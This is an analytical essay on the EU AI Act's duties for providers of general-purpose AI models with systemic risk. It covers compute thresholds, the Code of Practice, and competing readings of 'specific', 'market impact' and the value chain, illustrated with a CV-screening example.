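# Systemic risk in the EU AI Act and the duties of general-purpose AI model providers

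## The Act, the companies it covers and the model's path to users

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of them concern AI in particular uses, such as hiring, policing or medical devices. A separate chapter sets rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. Companies that offer the most capable of these models must also assess and mitigate "systemic risks at Union level". These are, broadly, large-scale risks that arise from the capabilities of such models and can spread through whatever others build on them.

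### From the model to the job applicant

Suppose a company trains a large language model and sells access to it over the internet. A software firm pays for that access and builds a recruitment tool that scores CVs and proposes a shortlist. An employer buys the tool to fill a post, and two hundred people apply. Most of them will never learn which model the tool used, and the company that trained the model will not know that they applied.

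Under the definitions in Article 3 of the Act, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. The company that trained the model is the model provider. The software firm is also a provider, but of a system, and is usually called a downstream provider. The employer is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority (private, non-professional use does not count). The Act calls the applicants "affected persons". The value chain is the whole chain from the model provider to the applicants.

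The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever its offices are. The European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets "placing on the market" broadly. In its questions and answers on the Guidelines of July 2025, which set out how it interprets the rules for models, it includes access through a programming interface, downloads, cloud services and integration into an application. It also includes some purely internal use, where the model runs a process essential to a service for outsiders.

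Under Recital 97 of the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. In the example, the language model is the model, and the recruitment tool, with its upload page, scoring instructions and ranked list, is a system. The Act's rules on high-risk uses apply to systems, while its rules on systemic risk apply to models. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. So the same rejected application may fall under two sets of rules, one based on the tool's purpose and the other on the underlying model's capabilities.

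Supervision is divided in the same way. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office, while a national authority would normally supervise the recruitment tool. But if the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the tool, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law generally known as the AI Omnibus, gives the AI Office exclusive competence over the tool as well, with exceptions for some sectors.

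The software firm may also want to change the model, for instance by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a few thousand past applications. It then becomes a downstream modifier, but it rarely takes on any of the duties of the model's provider. Under the Guidelines, a modifier counts as the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, the threshold is 10^25, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Even a modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data. The Commission says companies should be able to build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden. As a result, in nearly every chain like this one, a single company carries the duties for the model, however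 many others have adapted it.

### Two tiers of duties for models

According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, all providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request. They must also give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. In addition, they must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models need not produce the technical documentation or the information for downstream providers if they publish the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its architecture and information on its use. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

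Article 55 forms the second tier, and far fewer companies reach it. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure at which the Guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose at all. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a provider above it can argue that its model does not belong in the category. For models that do belong, Article 55(1), which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives in full, adds four duties:

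- (a) The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour.
- (b) It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, and their sources, whether these arise from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use.
- (c) It must track and document serious incidents, such as a death or a grave disruption of critical infrastructure, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible remedies.
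- (d) It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

A provider can evaluate its model and guard its servers largely in-house, but the events relevant to points (b) and (c) may happen two or three companies further down the chain. Point (b) covers risks from "the use" of the model without specifying whose use. In the example, the use that affects applicants is the employer's, through a tool that the model provider did not design and may never have seen. Article 53 requires the model provider to send information down the chain, but neither it nor Article 55 requires the software firm or the employer to send any back.

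### Which texts bind

The Act's articles are binding law throughout the Union. Its recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, give the lawmakers' reasons and contain much of what they wrote about systemic risk. Courts use the recitals to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain.

The Guidelines have even less legal force. The European Commission acknowledges that they are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it will base its enforcement on them. A company that departs from the Guidelines does not break the law by doing so, but it can expect to have to defend its reading of the Act to the Commission.

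Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its third, the Safety and Security Chapter, corresponds to Article 55. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they demonstrated compliance another way. However, the Code's statement of objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, includes the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

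Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Complying with such a standard creates a "presumption of conformity", but only for the obligations that the standard covers. Some legal scholarship describes adherence to the Code as creating this presumption, but the articles do not support that description.

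Where a presumption of conformity applies, the regulator must start from the position that the company complies and show otherwise. A signatory of the Code instead has a recognised way of making its case, which the AI Office may still find insufficient. In 2026, the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code through an implementing act. According to recital 41, such approval was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". This is only a recital, but it agrees with the articles on this point. Both articles still use the word "approved", but according to the same recital, it is enough that the Commission has assessed a code as adequate.

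### Who has signed the Code

The European Commission currently lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Pleias. Euronews (2025) reported about 26 companies in the first round.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security Chapter and, according to the trade publication TechInformed, accused the rest of the Code of overreach. It has therefore accepted the Code's method for dealing with systemic risk, but not the chapter on what to tell the companies that build on its models. No company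 based in China had signed at the outset, according to TechInformed, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the present list.

The Act applies to these companies even if they do not sign the Code. A provider that does not follow the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the European Commission judges whether they are adequate. The companies can sign later, because the Commission has set no deadline.

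### The timetable

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. For the first year the AI Office could not impose fines, and it undertook to treat signatories that had not implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). For models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A recruitment tool may therefore still run on an older model whose provider does not yet have to comply.

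The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment. For AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices and toys, it postponed them to 2 August 2028.

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because, according to recital 40, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They did not postpone model providers' duties, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) and the law firm Cooley's summary both stress. In the recruitment example, neither the software firm nor the employer owes the Act's high-risk duties until December 2027, although other law, such as data protection and equal treatment law, still applies to them. If the model carries systemic risk, its provider is for now the only company in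 the chain with a general duty under the Act to assess and mitigate risk.

That provider may be unable to discover the relevant harm. Suppose the model tends to mark down CVs with a long gap in employment, and one suitable applicant in 200 loses a place on a shortlist as a result. An employer with 200 applicants misses one good candidate and doesn't notice. A software firm with 500 such customers would find 500 cases among 100,000 applications, if it knew what to look for. If 50 such firms have built similar tools on the same model, 25,000 places are lost. Many of those losses fall on the same people, because someone marked down by one tool will probably be marked down by the next.

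No employer or software firm in this example has caused harm on that scale alone, and the model provider has not rejected anyone. The total harm may not count as a systemic risk, because Article 3(65) ties that term to the capabilities of the most advanced models. But Article 55 gives the task of assessing systemic risk to the model provider alone, and it is unclear whether a duty on one company can cover harm that appears only when all the uses are added together.

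## Risk specific to the most capable models

Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", whether through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and similar interests. And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The 25,000 lost places in the recruitment example might well meet the conditions on impact and spread. Specificity is harder to show, because even a harm that reaches millions of people through thousands of products falls outside the definition if it does not stem from high-impact capabilities.

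Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It doesn't list particular abilities, such as writing malware or designing molecules, or set a fixed level. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accordingly describe a threshold that rises as capabilities increase, so a model that meets it one year may not meet it the next.

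### How a model enters the class

The definition describes a risk, but the duties in Article 55 attach to models, so the Act also needs a rule for identifying those models. Under *Article 51*, a model can qualify in two ways. It qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators are to establish with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". It also qualifies if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. In making that decision, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of users.

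The Commission had not yet specified the technical tools when it issued the Guidelines, so identifying models with systemic risk depended mostly on the presumption based on training compute above 10^25 operations.

As a general rule, the provider counts towards the 10^25 all the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computation for all 100, unless it makes the data public. It need not count safety evaluations or failed experiments. When it trains a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent" model, which is called distillation, it does not count the parent's training. The estimate may be off by up to 30%.

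Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model passes the threshold or when the provider learns that it will. Providers reserve computing capacity long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the training computation before the main training run begins. A notification can therefore arrive before there is a model to test. The notification must contain the estimated computation, to two significant figures, and the method used to estimate it. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider.

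### Weak capabilities and good safeguards

A provider can use its notification to argue under Article 52(2) that its model, "exceptionally" and "due to its specific characteristics", presents no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission must hear the provider before rejecting the arguments, but the duties apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model leaves the class once the Commission has informed the provider. The provider must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

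The one argument that the Guidelines set out in detail is that the model is not capable enough to be classed as having systemic risk. For example, a company might train a model using 1.2 × 10^25 operations and find that it scores well below the leading models. It could submit the benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished, together with details such as the model's architecture and size. The Commission would also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the argument is more likely to succeed for a model at 1.2 × 10^25 than for one at 10^26.

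Under paragraph 40 of the Guidelines, a provider cannot cite existing or planned mitigations to argue that its model poses no systemic risk. In the Commission's view, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but reliably refuses to do so still poses the risk, though the provider may count the refusals towards its duty to mitigate.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) read the Act differently, arguing in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for classification. Otherwise, they say, every leading model would count as systemically risky, even one that posed no such risk because its guardrails were near-perfect. Article 52(2) gives this reading some support because it allows a provider to concede that its model meets the capability requirement and still deny that it poses a systemic risk. That would make little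 sense if capabilities alone determined classification. The European Commission accepts this in principle, since its questions and answers allow a provider to argue that a model poses no systemic risk "for other reasons", but the Guidelines give no example of such a reason.

The Commission has the better argument on safeguards. Users find ways around them, and a provider can weaken them in an update. If a model could leave the systemic-risk class because of its safeguards, its provider would no longer have any duty under Article 55 to maintain them. For now, a provider that wants to rebut the presumption will have to show that its model's capabilities are weak or find another reason, as yet unnamed.

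### How well computation tracks capability

The case for using computation is mainly practical, because a provider can estimate it in advance and express it as a single number. But the Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), regulators should use such thresholds to detect models that may need oversight, then examine those models by other means and update the thresholds over time. The Act takes a fairly similar approach, because a provider can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

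A fixed threshold, however, covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. Few of those could be among the "most advanced" in any ordinary sense. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, concludes that regulators will have to cope with many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

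Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 are a reason not to raise the threshold very far. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it backed a Californian law, but since June it has recommended 10^25. The forum user backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figures include the later stages of training and that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. The figures do not cover every model, and a reply in the same thread suggests that Anthropic's largest ones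 may exceed 10^26.

The EU threshold already matches the level Anthropic now recommends. McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^25 to cover more Claude models than one of 10^26, which implies that some fall between the two. Raising the threshold tenfold would spare the Commission dozens of unremarkable models, but it would also remove the presumption from some of the best. Even if the threshold stays the same, efficient developers may be able to stay below it. Suppose that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of capability every year. A model that takes 4 × 10^25 operations today could then be matched in two years with 10^25, and a year later with half of that. Distillation widens the gap between counted computation and capability, because the small model acquires abilities from a parent model whose training does not count.

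A model below the threshold can still enter the class through the capability test, but someone then has to measure its capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method that places models on a single scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, without assuming any link between capability and computation. Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) publishes Anthropic's own figures for it. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches it, among other things, to write code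 and solve scientific problems, although the Act's count of computation does include that stage.

### Three readings of "specific"

Once a model is in the class, its provider must assess the systemic risks it poses. Which risks those are depends on how the word "specific" is read, and Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings.

What may be called the category reading requires a whole type of risk, such as help with cyberattacks or disinformation, to be found only in the most advanced models. This is perhaps the most literal reading, and the Commission's introduction to the Guidelines describes systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models". But older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation, if less well, so hardly any type of risk would qualify. The reading also fits badly with Recital 110, which gives as an example of systemic risk the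 ways in which "barriers to entry can be lowered, including for weapons development". Older models lower those barriers a little too, so even the lawmakers' own example would not qualify.

The level reading compares the size of the risk across models. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. If that combination is significantly higher for the most advanced models than for others, the risk is specific to them, even though lesser models pose it to some degree. Recital 110 supports this reading because it describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities. As Hacker and colleagues point out, the reading implies that a risk roughly equal in old and new models is not systemic, however high it is.

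Under the broad reading, a risk qualifies if it stems from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if other models have it too. Producing text and producing images are such capabilities, so nearly everything that goes wrong with language models would count. Hacker and colleagues would prefer the law to be worded more openly, but they reject this reading of the current wording. The Code lists narrower capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills, and the Guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as those of the leading models. Both are weak evidence against the broad reading, since they came after the Act and neither binds a court. Article 51 is stronger evidence because it ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and to very large amounts of computation, and there would be little point in measuring either if producing text were enough.

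They therefore settle on the level reading, which fits the text best but leaves two gaps. The Act does not specify which less advanced models serve as the comparison, which could be, for example, last year's leading model or the best one that anyone can download. It also does not specify how much higher the risk has to be.

### Weapons, discrimination and hallucination

Help for people who want to make biological weapons is the easiest case. It meets the broad reading but not the category reading, because older models also offer some help. On the level reading, the risk is systemic if the leading models give a would-be attacker significantly more help than their predecessors did. A provider can test for that, for instance by comparing how far people get with each model.

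Large-scale discrimination is harder to classify as a risk specific to the most capable models. Hacker and colleagues describe the research on model size and bias as mixed. Larger models with suitable training show less of some explicit biases, but implicit bias appears to grow with size in the Llama and GPT families. One large study found that bias varied with the model and the context, and that greater size did not guarantee fairness. Hacker and colleagues still conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk. They argue that the most advanced models are used for more purposes and trusted more, so a subtle bias in one of them does more damage. They also point out that the Code lists discrimination among the matters that providers must consider.

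This conclusion relies heavily on how widely companies use the models, and it is doubtful that wide use can make a risk "specific" to capabilities. Article 3(65) already treats reach as one way a risk can affect the Union market. If reach also established specificity, the first condition would add little to the second. But use and capability are hard to separate, because employers let a model rank applicants only once it has become good enough at reading CVs. In the recruitment example, a provider could object that an older model marks down gaps in employment just as often. The Commission could answer that no one would have let the older model draw up a shortlist unsupervised, and the definition does not settle which argument is right.

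Hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods as fact, becomes less frequent as models improve. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. They also cite other research, which matters because both models are long out of date, and it too finds that the rate falls with model size and with each generation. The risk per answer is therefore lower in the most advanced models, whereas the level reading requires it to be higher. The risk across all answers may still be higher if the better model is used more. At the rates above, an older model that gave one million answers would produce 400,000 hallucinations, and a better one that gave ten million would produce 2.9 million. But that increase comes entirely from use, so the objection about reach applies again.

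A better argument is that an advanced model may phrase a falsehood more convincingly and attach sources that look correct, so that more people act on it. The severity of each error could then rise faster than the number of errors falls. Hacker and colleagues consider this possible but dependent on the situation, and call it a "narrow road" to recognition as a systemic risk "at best". If this argument fails, hallucination remains a matter for the rules on high-risk systems, which do not apply yet and will not cover many ordinary chatbots when they do. Hacker and colleagues would themselves count hallucination as systemic when it damages public information on a large scale, but not when it produces an isolated falsehood about one person, even a grave one.

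Environmental harm, by contrast, meets the specificity requirement fairly easily. Larger models need more energy and water, and "reasoning" models, which compute for longer before they answer, need even more. The level reading may therefore require a provider to assess its model's electricity consumption but not the model's false statements, although the false statements are more closely related to its capabilities.

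### A dangerous model that is not general-purpose

In all these cases the model is at least general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a protein model that may not be. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, so users can design thousands of variants on a computer before making any in a laboratory. Its smallest version is free to download.

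Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and not based on measurements, and that other researchers doubt whether such tools add much to the danger. Still, if easier weapons development is a systemic risk under Recital 110, it seems odd for the duty to cover a chatbot that explains how to alter a virus but not a model that designs the proteins.

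On their own analysis, though, ESM3 is currently outside the class because of the generality requirement, not the specificity requirement. Article 3(63) requires a general-purpose model to show "significant generality". Recital 98 associates this with a billion parameters or more, and even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. However, the Guidelines use an indicative test based on whether a model can generate language, images or video, and they list a model of "physical systems" as an out-of-scope example. Paragraph 20 allows exceptions for models that fail the test but display significant generality. For ESM3 to qualify, the Commission would have to accept that a wide range of tasks within protein science is enough.

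ESM3 also falls below the computation threshold for systemic risk. Qureshi and colleagues give a figure of 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of that threshold. They attribute it to the smallest version, but a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter for each unit of training data, gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 for a model of that size. The figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the smallest version, which anyone can download, is below even the 10^23 threshold in the Guidelines for treating a model as general-purpose.

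The quickest remedy they propose is for the Commission to interpret "generality" more broadly and then designate ESM3. Annex XIII partly supports this reading because it mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. They would also like the Commission to revise the Guidelines, which it can do on its own. The most thorough remedy would be to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model even if it is not general-purpose, but that requires new legislation.

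### When the frontier moves on

If high-impact capabilities are defined by comparison with the "most advanced" models, a model may cease to have them on the day a competitor releases a better one, even if it is no safer than before and millions of people still use it. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem". They add that if progress stalled and many models reached a similar level, it would be unclear which were the most advanced. As evidence that models behind the frontier can do serious harm, they cite image generators that produce fake nude pictures of real people, and old AI systems in banks that fail repeatedly.

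In practice, a model does not leave the class as easily as the objection suggests. The presumption depends on a fixed amount of computation, which does not shrink as the model ages. The Guidelines describe only two ways for a provider to remove its model from the class. The provider can present arguments with its notification, when the model is usually new. If the Commission has designated the model, the provider can also request a reassessment, at the earliest six months after the designation and on grounds that have arisen since. Raising the threshold would probably release many older models at once, but the Commission would have to decide to do so.

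Individual risks can more easily stop being specific to the most advanced models. Suppose a model released in 2026 gives far more help with cyberattacks than any lesser model, and by 2028 a dozen cheap models give the same help. On the level reading, the risk is then no longer specific to the most advanced models. The provider of the 2026 model could argue that it no longer needs to assess that risk, although the model is as useful to attackers as before. This argument has some merit, because an attacker could turn to one of the cheap models, so stricter controls on the old one would achieve little. It does not work for discrimination or false information, because the people affected did not choose the model and better controls on a widely used one would help them directly.

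Lawmakers may still have good reasons to confine the duty to a few models. Hacker and colleagues mention sparing small companies a disproportionate burden, giving everyone a clear line, and concentrating enforcement on the most likely sources of harm. But they object that the Act presents this practical choice as a fact about risk, as if only the most advanced models could endanger society. They propose defining systemic risk as serious harm that can spread through the value chain, whatever model it comes from. A separate provision would set out which providers have to act, based for instance on the amount of computation, benchmark scores, release date or company size.

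The separation would not by itself impose duties on the provider of a popular older model, because the second provision could still exclude that model. It would matter more to providers already in the class. At present, the word "specific" both helps to select the models and limits the risks their providers must assess. Under the proposal it would do neither, so the provider of a leading model could no longer leave hallucination, or bias in a recruitment tool, out of its assessment on the grounds that older models have the same fault.

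## Market impact, reach and spread through the value chain

Under Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, a risk specific to the most capable models counts as systemic only if it is also large. Its impact on the Union market must be "significant", and it must be able to spread "at scale" across the value chain. The Act does not quantify either condition.

### Two small words in the definition

The market impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to people's health, safety and security, their fundamental rights, or society in general. Read literally, the "or" after "reach" means that a regulator who can trace a significant market impact to the models' wide use need not show any effect on these other interests. Hacker and colleagues leave out this alternative. In their breakdown, a risk must be significant for rights, health, safety or society, and reach is part of the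 condition on spread. But the word "reach" belongs to the condition on market impact, and lawmakers would hardly have written "or" after it if an effect on the other interests were always required.

Reach is not enough without harm, however, because risk under Article 3(2) combines the probability of harm with its severity. A spelling checker on every phone has enormous reach but poses hardly any risk. Reach can instead substitute for harm to the listed interests, such as health and safety. If an update made a leading model misread decimal commas, and thousands of accounting products built on it issued wrong invoices for a week, many firms would lose money because the model is in so many products. Nobody's health or safety would suffer, and it would be a stretch to speak of harm to society as a whole. On the literal reading of "or", this risk would still meet the condition on market impact,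 whether or not it is specific to advanced models.

The last clause, "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", could refer to the risk, to the negative effects or to the impact. If it refers to the effects, a risk that qualifies through reach need not be able to spread, which would make some sense, since a model with wide reach has spread already. If it refers to the risk, it is enough that a fault or a dangerous ability passes from the model into the products built on it. In the recruitment example, the tendency to mark down gaps in employment passes into all 50 tools, even before anyone has lost a place. If it refers to the impact, the consequences for the market must be able to spread, for instance from the tools to employers who hire less suitable people.

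Appendix 1.2.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* applies the value-chain condition to a risk's impact, requiring that "said impact can be propagated at scale across the value chain". This fits badly with biological attacks, which Appendix 1.4 includes among four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory has to identify as systemic. Someone who wants a chatbot's help to make a pathogen needs only one account. The resulting epidemic would do great damage to the Union market, but it would spread from person to person, not from model provider to software firm to employer. The model's ability to help does pass along the value chain, because any product built on the model may offer the same help.

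It therefore seems better to read the clause as referring to the risk. The Code allows this reading because, where Appendix 1 is in doubt, signatories are to interpret it in light of the Act's definitions. The choice of reading has little practical effect for the four specified risks, but it could matter for the others, which a signatory has to test individually against the definition.

### What counts as the Union market

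The European Union adopted the Act under Articles 16 and 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 16 concerns personal data. The rules on general-purpose models rest on Article 114, which allows the Union to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works properly. Because this is a power over the market, one can argue that an "impact on the Union market" in Article 3(65) means economic consequences such as lost output, distorted competition or higher prices. The Act's origins in product-safety law also support this reading.

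The wording gives the economic reading more support than the Treaty does. Article 3(65) requires a market impact "due to" negative effects on rights or health, so the market impact is a consequence of the harm to rights, and someone still has to show it. If every serious violation of rights were itself a market impact, the words "on the Union market" would be redundant.

Hacker and colleagues concede that the wording requires a separate market impact, but they prefer a constitutional reading. In their view, law creates the Union market and sets its limits, and fundamental rights are part of that law, so a practice that violates rights on a large scale damages the market even if no company's turnover falls. They rely on Annex III, whose high-risk uses go far beyond commercial transactions, and on the purpose of the Act. Under Article 1(1), in AGORA's copy, that purpose is to improve the internal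 market "while ensuring a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights". They also regard a purely economic test as a relic of the history of systemic risk as a concept in finance.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, supports both sides. It also rests on Article 114, and its provisions on systemic risk do not mention the market, so the Treaty basis does not require lawmakers to define systemic risk in economic terms. But the lawmakers had this earlier text available when they wrote the AI Act, and they still added a market condition.

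The disagreement is narrower in practice than in theory. When Hacker and colleagues apply the definition to discrimination, they argue that biased hiring tools keep workers out of the jobs that suit them best and that biased credit scoring restricts some groups' access to capital. These are economic arguments, so someone who held the economic reading could accept them. The choice of reading matters mainly for harms whose economic effects are hard to trace, such as damage to a person's reputation or to public debate before an election.

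For those harms, Hacker and colleagues want Commission guidelines or a new recital to clarify that market impact includes effects on fundamental rights. In the longer term, they would delete the market condition and keep only the condition of negative effects on the listed interests. That would make it easier to treat manipulation or discrimination as systemic. It would also remove reach as an alternative to market impact, so the faulty invoices would probably no longer meet the definition. Lawmakers have not taken up the proposal so far. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed other definitions in Article 3 but not this one.

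### Energy use as a test case

The environment is not among the interests listed in Article 3(65). The omission looks deliberate because Article 3(49) includes "serious harm to property or the environment" among the outcomes that define a serious incident. But Article 1(1) names environmental protection, along with democracy and the rule of law, in its reference to the rights in the Charter, the EU's bill of rights. Pollution and heat also harm public health, which is on the list. The European Commission's Code includes environmental risks among the examples that signatories must draw on when they compile their list of possible systemic risks. A provider could therefore hardly defend leaving the environment out altogether.

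The market condition could also be met, even on the economic reading. Hacker and colleagues cite work by the European Environment Agency and the European Central Bank on how climate change affects the economy, and conclude that advanced models' contribution to climate change is a systemic risk. The weak point in this argument is that one model's share of climate change may not have a significant impact on the Union market, even though climate change as a whole certainly does.

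The 50 recruitment tools in the example process five million applications. If each application took one watt-hour of electricity, an assumption for illustration only, the tools would together use five megawatt-hours, little more than a household uses in a year. The total becomes large only when it includes every use of the model, and perhaps only when it includes every leading model. Article 3(65) uses the plural "models", which could support adding them together, but under the Code each signatory considers the systemic risks "stemming from the model", in the singular.

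The condition on spread is the hardest for environmental harm to meet, and Hacker and colleagues do not apply it to that harm. Emissions spread through the atmosphere and higher electricity prices through the power grid, and both reach people who have nothing to do with AI. If the impact itself has to travel along the value chain, as the Code requires, environmental harm arguably fails the condition. If the risk only has to grow as the model moves down the chain, environmental harm meets it, because each new product adds to the electricity the model consumes. A provider that wanted to leave energy use out of its assessment would have a better argument on this condition than on market impact.

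### Where the law counts users

The EU AI Act comes closest to measuring reach in Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk. Five of the seven criteria concern the model itself: its parameters, training data, training computation, input and output types, and performance on benchmarks and other evaluations. The other two concern its users. Point (f) is whether the model has "a high impact on the internal market due to its reach", which the Commission must presume once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. Point (g) is the number of registered end-users, with no threshold.

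The threshold of 10,000 business users is low for an economy with tens of millions of businesses, but meeting it has a limited effect. It creates only a presumption of high market impact, which the Commission then weighs with the other criteria, whereas meeting the computation threshold creates a presumption that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. Point (f) also does not require any harm. It measures a model's presence in the market, whereas Article 3(65) concerns a risk's effect on the market.

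The annex still helps to interpret Article 3(65), because both provisions refer to an impact on the market due to reach. If a model can be presumed to have a high impact because of its number of business customers, the lawmakers cannot have thought that market impact always had to be a measured economic loss. This somewhat weakens the economic reading, but it does not show that a violation of rights is a market impact.

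It is less clear whom to count. In the recruitment example, 50 software firms are customers of the model provider, and they serve 25,000 employers. If "business users" means companies with an account at the model provider, as the word "registered" suggests, the recruitment tools add 50 to the total. If it includes companies that use the model through someone else's product, they add 25,000, and recruitment alone is enough for the presumption. A model that anyone can download without registering may have no registered users at all.

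Appendix 1.3.3 of the European Commission's Code is clearer on this point. It lists the numbers of business users and end-users among the possible sources of systemic risk, and end-users include people who reach the model through a system built on it. A signatory therefore has to consider more than its own customers. Even so, neither text includes the applicants, because the law measures reach by who uses a model rather than whom it affects. The tools handle five million applications, but the people who sent them use neither the model nor the tools, so they appear in no user statistics.

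Appendix 1.2.2 of the Code also lists reach as a "contributing" characteristic of systemic risks, meaning that the risk grows with the model's reach. Five other characteristics have the same status: the risk grows with the model's capabilities, materialises quickly, sets off further risks, is hard to reverse, or allows a few actors to cause disproportionate harm. The Code does not specify how many of these a risk should have or how to weigh them. Different characteristics also matter for different risks. A biological attack needs only a few people with access to the model, while discrimination does most damage when many companies use it.

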